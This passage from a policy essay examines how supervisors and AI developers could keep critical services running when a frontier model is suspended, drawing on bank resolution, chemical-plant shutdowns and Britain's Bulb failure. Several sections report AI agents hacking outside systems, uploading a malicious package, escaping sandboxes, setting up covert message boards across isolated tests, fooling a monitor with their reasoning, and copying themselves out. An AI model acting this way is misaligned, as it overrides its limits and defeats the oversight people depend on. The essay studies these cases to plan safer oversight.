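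This is the main weakness of the comparison with banks, but it does not apply to every suspension. A developer can run out of money while its model still works well, and a model may be dangerous only when certain people use it. A supervisor who lets some users keep the model has to judge how much of the danger remains when only they can use it.

As before, *H* is the expected harm from leaving the model running for everyone, and *D* is the cost of stopping it for everyone. Suppose the users who keep the model account for a share *a* of the danger and a share *b* of the disruption. The total loss is then *aH* + (1 − *b*)*D*, which is lower than the loss from a full stop when

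*aH* < *bD*

If the danger *H* is $12 billion and the disruption *D* is $10 billion, a supervisor who must either stop the model for everyone or leave it running for everyone should stop it. But hospitals and other critical users might account for 70% of the disruption and only 2% of the danger, because few attackers work there. Letting them keep the model would cut the total loss from $10 billion to about $3.2 billion. But if the model itself is misbehaving, those users might also account for 70% of the danger. The loss would then be $11.4 billion, which is worse than a full stop.

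### What each reason for intervening allows

| Reason for intervening | Who can the same model keep serving? | Is an older version a safe substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Everyone | Yes, but switching makes nobody safer |
| Poor governance or missed reporting | Everyone, until a deadline | Seldom any safer, because the same company runs it |
| Narrow flaw in safeguards | Everyone, with the affected capability blocked | Often, though it may share the flaw |
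| Dangerous capability open to any user | Vetted users only | Yes, if tests show that it lacks the capability |
| Stolen weights | Everyone, once the developer has closed the breach | It makes no difference to the thief's copy |
| Model acting against instructions | No one, until the cause is known | Only if it passes the same tests |

The bank comparison works best when the developer is insolvent. The model is as safe the day after the bankruptcy as the day before, provided someone keeps paying the staff who watch for misuse. An older version might be cheaper to run, but customers would have to adapt to it with no gain in safety.

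Missed reporting is harder to judge because the supervisor may not know what the developer has left out. Reporting deadlines are short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 hours in California for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours in New York for safety incidents, and two days under the EU's code of practice for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that reports a day late has broken the rule, but the delay has not made its model more dangerous. The supervisor can reasonably leave the service running while inspectors find out what happened, and punish the company in other ways, such as blocking new releases. If the developer still withholds the facts at the deadline, the supervisor should assume they are bad. Switching to an older version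 of the model wouldn't help much, because the same managers would be reporting on it.

When a model's safeguards have a flaw, whether it can safely keep running depends largely on how narrow the flaw is. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock one behaviour from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. After the June suspension, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. A low score supports blocking the affected requests and leaving everything else on. Car regulators already do something similar. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, in which the company sent out a software update with new alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on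 the road.

A blocked capability remains in the model's weights, so another jailbreak could bring it back. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should restrict models after release, notes that training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. An older model may share the weakness. In June, Opus 4.8 could reproduce the hacking demonstration that had alarmed officials, so sending blocked requests to it did not take that ability away from users. Doing so did keep users from getting whatever else Fable 5 might have revealed by the same method.

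If a universal jailbreak gives access to a dangerous capability, or the developer released the model without adequate safeguards, any user might be an attacker. *Deployment Corrections* gives the example of someone using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would keep serving the model to a list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. The US government also began with a list when it restored Mythos 5 in June. But most critical users don't need the dangerous capability. A hospital that uses the model to sort referral letters doesn't need advice on pathogens, so it would be better off with a tested older version than with special access to the dangerous one. Vetted access makes more sense for defenders who need the dangerous capability.

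A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards. Suspending lawful users or switching them to an older version does nothing about the stolen copy. Suspension could even help the thief if some of those users are looking for vulnerabilities to repair before the thief can exploit them. The developer may have to take its servers offline briefly if the intruder is still copying files. It should also expect the thief to study the weights for jailbreaks that work on the public service, and such a jailbreak would justify separate restrictions.

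A model can also escape without a human stealing it. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies contain no explicit response for a model that has copied itself out of their computers but failed to improve itself further. A supervisor would then have to deal with the escaped copy and would also have reason to distrust every copy still in service.

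### A model that acts against instructions

An AI agent is a model connected to a program that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its agents broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The agents had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

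Anthropic was running these exercises itself, so vetting customers would not have prevented them. Close monitoring might not have been enough either. One of the company's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the monitor's input, the figure rose to about 50%. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

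Serving no one is therefore a cautious starting point for this kind of failure, but it may be too strict for some uses. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely where nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and its products have safeguards that the exercises lacked. A supervisor could first restore the model without tools, so that it could write answers but not act on them. That might be enough for the hospital's referral letters, though the hospital would still need protection against bad answers.

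Restarting a suspended model is risky if its developer has cleaned up the damage but not corrected the behaviour that caused it. Between May and July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had also set up a message board to communicate between tests that were supposed to be separate. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service the agents had used, but they made a new board within days of the tests restarting.

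### Older and fine-tuned versions

An older model is usually less capable, so it is a reasonable substitute when the worry is what users can do with the new one, but it is not necessarily better behaved. Anthropic put several models through two simulated tests: a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and a set of coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

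| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action (hacking exercise) | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Any of the older models would have been a good replacement for Mythos 5 if a supervisor was worried about the first behaviour. For the second, switching to Sonnet 4.6 could have made things worse, and the best substitute was a newer version. The percentages probably overstate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use, since an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and models that concluded they were in a simulation were right. But the models ranked differently on the two tests, which is a good reason to check a fallback for the particular fault that led to the suspension.

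A supervisor's clearance of the standard Opus 4.8 does not cover customers' fine-tuned versions, which may behave differently. None of Anthropic's production models carried out a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after researchers deliberately trained it in settings that rewarded cheating. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on referral letters would be much less likely to create such a problem. Fine-tuned copies of the suspended model also need caution, because they start from the same weights and may keep its fault.

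Without test results, the supervisor has to guess whether to leave the older versions on. *Deployment Corrections* allows for withdrawing older versions too when it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. That may be sensible, but it would remove most customers' easiest fallback.

### Who counts as vetted?

Vetted access is only as good as the checks on who is using it. In April 2026, Anthropic limited an early version of Mythos to about 40 companies. A small group in a private online chat reportedly gained access to it on the day of the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security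 executive, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access.

Checking users is harder when they reach the model through another company. If a software supplier is on the list, its account might carry requests from 300 clinics, and the developer may not be able to tell a doctor from someone using a stolen password. The supplier would have to check its own customers and pass on enough information for the developer to cut off one clinic without cutting off the rest. Attackers would also have a strong reason to break into approved accounts. In another scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a developer considers continuing to serve its vetted customers but withdraws the model from everyone, because attackers using a leaked rival model could take over those customers' accounts.

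The checks a supplier must make depend on the suspension order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. But a nationality check would do little to stop a contractor from misusing a legitimate account, and a hospital might need to prove only that it is a hospital. No developer can build all these checks in an evening, so a supervisor who wants the option of vetted access has to ask for it before a crisis.

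### How a chemical plant shuts down

Abruptly cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. If the pumps stop while a tank of hot liquid is in the middle of a reaction, the cooling stops too, but the reaction goes on producing heat. In a safer shutdown, the operators first close off the supply of new ingredients. They keep cooling the tank until the reaction has died down, then release the pressure, and turn off the power last.

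Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. Engineers plan the order in advance and add several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, an automatic system closes valves if a measurement passes a set limit, and relief valves and containment deal with whatever gets past both. Under American workplace law, a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must likewise let the operator stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

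An immediate suspension order can bar new work but let work in progress finish when stopping it partway would be dangerous. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, no new flights could leave, but planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

The condition a system is left in also matters. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Air brakes, which needed a running locomotive, helped hold it in place. The engine caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

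### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent may have dozens of unfinished actions when its model is suspended. In the four incidents Anthropic studied, each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An agent in the middle of such a run could not finish within the 90 minutes that Anthropic says officials gave the company in June, but it could probably stop in an orderly way if someone had designed it to.

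Suppose an agent at the invented hospital has to move 40 appointments because a doctor is ill. If it cancels all 40 before rebooking any, and the model stops suddenly after 12 new bookings, 28 patients have no appointment and may not know it. If the agent instead books each patient's new appointment before cancelling the old one, a sudden stop leaves at most one patient with two appointments.

Good ordering will not prevent every problem, so something has to clean up after the model is cut off. The program that carries out the model's requests can do this. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the account sends it. A supervisor can therefore cut off the model at once and let the program run a little longer to close anything still open, much as the cooling pumps keep running in the plant.

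Two papers suggest how the program could do this. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. Looking up a free appointment changes nothing, so it needs no repair. A letter already sent cannot be unsent, but a second letter can correct it, which is called compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs the agent's actions and, when a task cannot continue, compensates for them in reverse order. The system does not rely on the model to plan the recovery, because models can be expensive and unreliable at this. In a suspension, the simpler reason is that the model is unavailable or nobody trusts it.

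An orderly stop for the appointments agent could then go as follows:

1. The program accepts no new tasks from staff.
2. It refuses any further request from the model, starting with those that nobody could reverse.
3. It uses the log to complete or undo half-finished changes.
4. It cancels scheduled jobs and messages that have not gone out.
5. It withdraws the passwords and digital keys that the agent was using.
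6. It gives staff a list of everything it could not resolve.

Steps 4 and 5 guard against a smaller version of the Lac-Mégantic problem. A stopped agent is not yet safe to leave alone if it still has working passwords or a payment scheduled for midnight.

The hospital may also want another model to take over the job. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents whose users change their instructions halfway through. The system immediately withdraws the old run's permission to produce output and lets the new run inherit finished work. In tests that replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. A suspended agent also needs to lose its permission immediately, but a different model could not reuse the old one's internal calculations and would have to work from the log.

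Few agents are likely to be ready for rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to do it. The survey also warns that an agent restored from a saved state may repeat earlier actions, such as paying the same bill twice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding way to interrupt an agent, since it requires saved states and a prepared remedy for each action. A hospital could avoid much of this work by not letting its agent take actions that are hard to reverse.

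The right sequence also depends on why the supervisor is stopping the model. If the developer is insolvent, an agent can safely finish the current patient's booking. If the model is acting against instructions, it could do more damage the longer it runs, so the program should immediately stop acting on its output and clean up without it. The agent must also be unable to change the controls. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that were meant to shut the plant down safely.

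An agent also needs a reliable way to stop itself. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's computer. Agents can also obey too easily. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should come through a channel that verifies the sender.

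### Other differences from banks

The most obvious remaining difference is speed. An AI supervisor has no weekend pause in which to work, and an agent can take many actions while officials are still discussing the order. Most decisions about who keeps access, and to which version, therefore have to be made before the emergency.

A suspension also crosses borders more easily than a bank closure. A foreign bank often has a local branch or subsidiary, with staff and assets that the local authority can supervise. An American developer may serve a hospital in Lyon over the internet without any such presence in France. If the US government orders the developer to stop, French officials cannot make it continue, however safe they think the hospital's use is. They may be able to protect the hospital only by ensuring it has another model to use.

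Selling the business would be harder too. A buyer would need enough computers to serve the customers, people who understand the model, and security good enough to protect the weights. Rival developers and the largest cloud hosts best fit this description, so a sale could leave customers dependent on even fewer firms. Export controls might rule out foreign buyers.

Even a successful transfer to another company's model would not give customers quite the same service. Two models can give different answers to the same referral letter, as Roberts found, and the hospital has to discover those differences before they affect patients. Bank deposits are easier to transfer because a pound is worth the same at any bank, so a depositor needs little more than a new account number.

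A suspended model is easier to bring back than a closed bank. A bank in trouble can lose its deposits in a day, and once an authority has closed it, the old bank seldom reopens. A model's weights don't deteriorate while it is off, so if the developer can prove that it has fixed the problem, the supervisor can bring back the same model, though some customers may have left by then.

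## What would a developer's continuity plan contain, and who would run it?

An AI developer's continuity plan would be the counterpart of a bank's living will. Existing proposals for AI cover parts of such a plan.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, matches six features of bank regulation since 2008 to possible rules for AI. Mehta's equivalent of a bank's living will is "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans". Developers would commit in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, which would expose hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta does not say who would keep serving users or who would pay for it. The proposal also covers only models that developers use internally, so it would miss most of the dependent services that matter to a supervisor.

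*Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers agree fallbacks with safety-critical customers, write them into contracts, decide who can order a restriction and train staff to carry it out. Developers' own policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one policy for mentioning a return to an earlier version of a model or, as a last resort, its removal from the market, without explaining what would trigger these steps or how the company would carry them out.

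### The contents of the plan

| Item | What the developer prepares | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Register of critical users | Who they are, how to reach them and what they lose without the model | Inference from bank rules |
| Selective controls | Ways to cut off one account, region or capability | *Deployment Corrections* |
| Older model | A fallback with enough computers to run it | *Deployment Corrections*; regular tests with users are an inference |
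| Host and supplier contracts | Terms that survive an intervention | Inference from bank rules |
| Retained staff | Key posts, with money to keep people in them | Inference from bank rules |
| Weights and logs | Secure copies that another operator or an investigator could use | Inference |
| Notices | Messages for people and for software | *Deployment Corrections*; messages for software are an inference |
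| Drills | Practice suspensions | *Deployment Corrections* and Mehta propose exercises; switching off real users is an inference |
| Reopening conditions | Tests, testers and a timetable | *Deployment Corrections*; fixed pass marks and deadlines are an inference |

The register of critical users is probably the hardest item to complete. For each user, it should record the model and version, how long the service can be down before someone is in danger, the fallback and when the user last tested it, and a phone number that someone answers at night. A supervisor could use these entries to estimate the harm that would remain after users had switched to their fallbacks.

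The invented hospital would not appear in the developer's customer records, because it buys through a software supplier and perhaps a reseller. These companies may refuse to give their customer lists to a developer that could sell to the same customers directly. They could instead attach a code to each request from a critical user. The developer could then prioritize those requests without knowing who sent them, while the supplier kept the names and passed on any notices. The supervisor would have to check a sample of the codes, because most customers would want priority if it were free.

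A developer with finer controls than Anthropic had in June 2026 can avoid cutting off many users. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, agents built on a model work together to steal trade secrets about computer chips, and the developer responds by lowering customers' hourly request limits. Emergency services and energy companies it has already approved keep their normal limits, and staff contact other safety-critical customers to discuss fallbacks.

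These controls also have to work on the cloud hosts' platforms. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a direct line to cloud operators so they can shut down a model's computers as soon as the developer asks. The developer could use the same line to ask a host to keep particular machines on.

The contracts would borrow the main terms banks use. A host would keep providing computers as long as someone paid, accept instructions from an administrator, and let a new operator take over the contract. The developer would also license the host or administrator in advance to run the model for a limited time. These terms cannot override a government's ban on one model, but they could still require the host to run the older one.

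Money to retain staff helps only if the right people are allowed to work. If 12 of the 40 engineers who keep a developer's models running are foreign nationals, an order like the June directive would remove 30% of the team on the night they were most needed. The plan should list their posts so the supervisor can exempt them in the order itself.

For another operator to take over a model, the stored copy needs to include the weights, the classifiers, the standing instructions and the software that connects them. An administrator who received the weights of Fable 5 without its safeguards could end up offering the public something closer to Mythos 5. Each extra copy could also be stolen. One precaution would be to encrypt the copy and divide the key among the developer, a court and a trustee, so that any two of them could open it together.

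Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that none fully explains what operators must preserve after a stop or when they may resume. Some rules cover part of this. For example, Chinese measures for humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, require providers to keep records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat, and to notify users before a service ends.

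A notice should give the affected models, the fallback and the time of the next update, even if there will be nothing new to report. Software needs the same information in an error code. The developer could run a drill twice a year to test whether the software then switches models. After warning a tenth of its critical users, it would switch off a model for them for an hour and count how many kept working.

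A developer has to be able to meet the conditions for reopening. In June, the officials reportedly first demanded unbreakable safeguards, which a developer could not provide. A plan could instead require that the reported attack fail in at least 99 of 100 attempts, that outside testers find no equally dangerous method in two weeks, and that the supervisor decide within three days of getting the testers' results. *Deployment Corrections* compares this process to drug trials, in which an independent safety board investigates an illness and recommends whether to restart the trial, and regulators then review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials. A model might likewise return in some countries weeks before others.

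### A suspension hour by hour

Suppose a developer has 300 critical users and three models. A, the newest and most capable, serves 210 of them; B, last year's model, serves 60; and C, which is small and cheap, serves 30. One evening, the supervisor suspends A because anyone can use it to plan serious cyberattacks. Tests have shown that B lacks this ability.

Of A's 210 critical users, 160 have successfully run their software on B in a drill, and 38 have not. The remaining 12 are security teams that need A's hacking capabilities to find and fix vulnerabilities.

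| Time after the order | What happens | Critical users with a working model |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The developer confirms the order by calling the supervisor on an agreed number, then stops A on its own interface and at its cloud hosts | 90 |
| 10 minutes | A's error messages name B as the fallback, and the 160 tested services switch | 250 |
| 3 hours | Engineers finish loading B onto the computers that A was using, and ordinary customers get normal service | 250 |
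| 6 hours | Staff have telephoned the 38 untested users, and 15 have moved to B | 265 |
| 24 hours | Ten more have moved, and the supervisor lets nine of the security teams use A again | 284 |
| 3 days | Eight more users are running on B or another developer's model; outside testers receive the logs and a proposed fix | 292 |
| 3 weeks | A passes its tests and returns in stages | 300 |

The first three hours are difficult because B does not yet have enough computers. Suppose A normally handles 60% of the developer's requests, B 30% and C 10%. Moving all of A's customers to B at once would triple B's work. But if critical users make only a tenth of A's requests, moving them alone would increase B's work by a fifth. The developer can serve them immediately if it keeps 20% spare capacity on B and makes A's other customers wait. It needs a register of critical users to know whose requests to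 put first.

Drills also save time. If each call takes 20 minutes, five staff can reach the 38 untested users in about two and a half hours. Without any drills, they would have to call all 198 critical users outside the security teams, which would take about 13 hours.

At the end of the first day, 16 critical users still have no working model. Three are security teams waiting for approval, and the other 13 are relying on people to do the work. If one of those 13 is an ambulance service with too few dispatchers, it matters more than dozens of the users that have switched. The supervisor should check who the 13 are before taking comfort from the total number of users that have switched.

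The same developer would need to respond differently in other circumstances. If the supervisor distrusted all three models, B would be no use, and the critical users would need staff or other companies' models. If the developer had run out of money, nobody would need to switch that evening, but someone would have to pay the host by the end of the month.

### What Britain does when an energy supplier fails

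The timetable above assumes that the developer can still carry out its plan. After a collapse or seizure, someone else may have to. British energy regulation has rules for choosing a replacement when a supplier fails, as 29 did between July 2021 and May 2022 after wholesale prices rose sharply.

When an energy supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, usually appoints a supplier of last resort to take over the failed company's customers, who do not have to do anything. Ofgem's *SoLR Levy Offset Statutory Consultation* (2024) explains that their accounts switch without interrupting their gas or electricity, and that households keep any credit they had.

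Bulb, with 1.5 million customers, was too large for this. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) reports that officials doubted whether other suppliers could absorb more than a million households at once. The government instead used a special administration regime, created by a 2011 law. It lets a court appoint administrators for a failed energy supplier, and their first duty is to maintain supply at the lowest cost that is reasonably practicable. An ordinary insolvency administrator works mainly for the creditors and might have no reason to keep an essential service going.

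The court appointed three people from Teneo, an advisory firm, in November 2021. They ran Bulb day to day, while the government lent the money and approved the main financial decisions. Bulb kept service at normal levels throughout. The law had existed for ten years before this first use. Officials had prepared by testing scenarios between 2018 and 2020 and writing a handbook with draft court papers and a draft funding agreement.

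The handbook mainly covered how to start an administration and had no policy on how the administrators should buy energy. The government told Teneo to buy most of it a day ahead instead of fixing prices in advance, against Ofgem's advice to fix at least some. Teneo estimated that this saved about £241 million, but it could have cost more if prices had risen. An AI plan could have the same gap if it explained how an administrator takes control but not whether to sign a long contract for computers or rent them by the day.

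Leaving administration was slow. Teneo's advisers contacted 77 possible buyers and investors, and only one, Octopus Energy, made a final bid. In December 2022, 13 months after Bulb failed, the customers moved to a new company that Octopus bought. The new company could not pay dividends or lend money to the rest of the Octopus group until it had repaid the government. The six largest suppliers' share of household electricity customers rose from 82.8% to 87.8%.

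An energy supplier mostly buys energy and sends bills, while other companies own the pipes and wires, so its customers still get gas if it fails. The closest equivalent in AI is a reseller or small software company. If it collapsed, another could take over its accounts and send their requests to the same models. Appointing another seller does not help when a supervisor suspends the model itself, because the new seller could not provide that model either.

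### Who could run an AI service?

| Operator | Weights | Computing power | Safety staff | Legal rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under a monitor | Has them | Has contracts, if it can pay | Has them, if they stay | Keeps its rights, with conditions |
| A cloud host | May already run a copy | Owns it | Probably few who know the model | Needs a licence from the developer or a court |
| A bridge entity | Receives them in a transfer | Has to rent it | Has to keep the developer's | Needs a law or court order |
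| A rival, using its own model | Has its own | Has its own, but may lack spare capacity | Has its own | Needs contracts with the users |

Leaving the developer in charge, with an outside monitor, would change the least. In September 2026, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This would be a useful start, but evaluators examine a company's models. A monitor overseeing a restricted service would also need the power to forbid changes to the service's safeguards or list of approved users.

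In a scenario by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, government examiners work permanently inside a developer. They learn about its newest model months before the company gives formal notice, after which a separate team of specialists tests it. Resident examiners could quickly take on a monitor's duties because they would already know the systems and staff. But no monitor can keep a bankrupt company's computers running, and a supervisor would be right to want different managers if the existing ones had hidden a serious danger.

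A cloud host could continue service fastest if the developer suddenly collapsed, since it might already be running the model. Customers who use the model through the host's platform might notice nothing. Those who had bought directly from the developer would need new accounts, so the plan should include setting these up in advance for critical users. The host could keep a sound model running for a few weeks, but it might struggle to defend against a new jailbreak without the developer's specialists.

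The host may also have its own interests. Amazon was both an investor in Anthropic and its host when it reported the June jailbreak. Amazon may have acted properly, but a company in that position should not also decide whether the developer can resume service.

A bridge entity would hold the rights to the model but start without computers or staff of its own. It would rent the host's machines and employ the developer's engineers, much as Bulb's administrators kept Bulb running. Their consent matters even if a government seizes the weights, because the engineers can still resign. The arrangement also needs a law that puts continuity of service ahead of repaying creditors. Otherwise, an administrator might sell the weights to the highest bidder and close the service the same week.

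A rival with its own model would be the natural choice when nobody trusts the suspended one. It wouldn't need the old weights, and its safety staff would know the model they were watching. But users would need time to test the rival's model, and too many might arrive at once. A host could rent the failed developer's computers to the rival, as long as the developer's contract allowed the host to take them back quickly.

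After an insolvency, a cloud host could run the model while a bridge entity looked for a buyer. If the problem is a missed report or a narrow flaw in safeguards, monitoring the developer while it runs the model is probably enough.

### Who pays?

Suppose it costs a developer $500 million a month to serve all its users, critical users account for a tenth of that, and they need four months of service while someone finds a buyer or a replacement. The cost is

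$500 million × 0.1 × 4 = $200 million

Four months is twice the minimum that British bank rules set for service companies, but Bulb took 13 months. At the same rate of $50 million a month, that long would cost $650 million.

The estimate of a tenth is probably too low as well. A service with a tenth of the users still needs staff to watch for misuse and guard the model weights at all hours. If those staff cost $25 million a month, the four-month bill rises to $300 million. But critical users would normally keep paying for what they use. If they paid $40 million a month, the four-month shortfall would be $140 million.

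The developer could hold this money in a reserve, which a trustee would have to keep separate from the company's other assets so that creditors couldn't claim it in a bankruptcy. The host's contract would also have to let an administrator keep a tenth of the computers and give up the rest. If the developer had rented everything on a long lease and the administrator had to honour it, the $200 million would last less than two weeks.

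A levy would spread the cost across the industry. If customers of all AI developers spent $50 billion a year, a charge of 0.4% would raise $200 million. In Britain, energy network companies first pay the extra costs of a supplier of last resort, and Ofgem's *SoLR Levy Offset Policy Consultation* explains that all consumers then bear them. Customers of careful suppliers therefore help pay for the failures of careless ones. To reduce this, Ofgem's *SoLR Levy Offset* (2024) proposed recovering some of the money from any value left in the failed company.

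A levy costs more when the regulator lets financially weak companies into the market. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* attributes supplier failures to wholesale prices, but finds that Ofgem's earlier licensing and monitoring had made them more likely and more expensive. An AI levy could have the same problem if nobody checks developers' finances.

Critical users could also pay for their own protection. Divided equally among the 300 users, $200 million comes to about $667,000 each, or $167,000 a year over four years. An electricity company might easily afford that, but a small hospital could not. Charging by use would be fairer, although a user's bill is a poor guide to how much harm an interruption would do.

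Reserves and levies can both run out, so a plan also needs a lender. The British government initially agreed to lend Bulb's administrators up to £1.7 billion, and by January 2023 it expected the rescue to cost £3.02 billion before repayments. It planned to recover any shortfall from energy customers. The Independent's *Octopus Energy to repay £3bn of taxpayer money used for Bulb takeover* reports that the repayment covered all but about £6 million of the cost. Octopus Energy's *UK Government reaps £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* (2024) describes a profit, but that figure seems to leave out much of what the government spent on Bulb before the sale.

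Cheaper energy contributed greatly to the good result. In November 2022, the official forecast of the total cost was £6.49 billion. An administrator for an AI developer would be similarly uncertain about the price of computers, but could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing a price with the host in advance.

### Which developers would need a plan?

Mehta proposes a category called "Systemically Important AI Institution", modelled on the stricter rules for the largest global banks. It would cover developers whose failure or compromise could seriously affect the whole AI industry because of their models' capabilities, their concentration of computing power or the number of other systems built on their models. Major computing providers would also face the strictest rules, while small projects would have little paperwork.

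For individual models, Mehta suggests estimating the possible reach of a failure as

*ECAR* = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* measures how independently the model can act, and *R* measures how many users and systems it could affect if it misbehaved. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous system for *A* and its most widely used system for *R*. If two models have the same *C* and *A*, but *R* is 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other, the first scores eight times as high and needs stronger safeguards.

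*R* measures the danger of leaving a model on. A continuity plan should be based on the harm from turning it off, which can be quite different. A popular writing assistant could have a high *R* and hardly any critical users, while a little-known model used by several ambulance services would have a low *R* and a strong need for a plan. A better test for continuity would start with the register and count the harm that remained after every user had switched to a fallback.

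In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to come from one or a few companies, because training is expensive and serving each extra user is cheap. They suggested that regulators might eventually treat these companies like public utilities and require them to minimize and report outages. They also wanted models to be easier to exchange, as British and European rules have made some banking services. Such requirements would help critical users more directly than a high rank on a list of important companies.

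*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. One possible trigger is a company's yearly spending on AI research. Regulating the company makes sense for continuity because the company has the contracts, staff and cash. But a trigger based on research spending would miss a small company whose old model had become essential to a few hospitals.

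Mehta also warns that governments could abuse these powers, for example to punish a developer that had fallen out of political favour. Developers should be able to challenge their designation in court, and the powers should expire unless lawmakers renew them. A register of critical users also needs safeguards, because a hostile government or a thief could use it to see which services an attack on the model would hurt most. Mehta suggests keeping customer data and weights out of the reports that developers send to the government. A continuity register would have to include some customer data, so the supervisor should get totals in normal times and names only in an emergency.

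Designation does not give a developer a lender. Central banks can lend to banks in a panic, but Mehta points out that no equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has already spread. A government could still lend to a developer whose only problem was bankruptcy.

### Should the government take over a failed developer?

A much larger intervention would be for the government to take over the service permanently. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the two companies may never make enough profit to satisfy investors, because training is expensive, new models lose their advantage within months, and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. If the companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the United States to turn them into public agencies.

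Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The part that runs them would resemble a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries. They point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

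Their economic argument makes a takeover somewhat less necessary. If the leading models are as interchangeable as they say, most users of a failed developer could move to another one. The case for public ownership would then depend on their other reasons, such as democratic control and freedom from advertising. Public ownership might still help critical users who could not switch, but supporting those users for a few months would cost far less than buying the company.

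Salaries would be a problem in the first weeks. Schneier and Sanders accept that employees who want more money can leave, which may be reasonable for a research laboratory with years to rebuild, but a running service can't go without security staff while it hires replacements. An administrator would probably have to keep paying existing salaries for several months, whatever the government decided later.

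A public owner would also face a new form of the supervisor's conflict. The US government moved slowly in 2026 when it had to replace Claude in its own departments. If it owned a model that millions of people used, it would have to judge the danger of its own service while also answering for the disruption if it shut that service down. An agency in that position would need a separate supervisor with the power to stop it.

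Schneier and Sanders propose nationalisation for companies that investors abandon, not as a response to a dangerous model. But their division between research and operations could help in an ordinary insolvency. If a developer already kept separate accounts, contracts and staff for the two, an administrator could stop paying for the next model and spend the remaining money on running the current one.

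## What must businesses and public bodies prepare for themselves?

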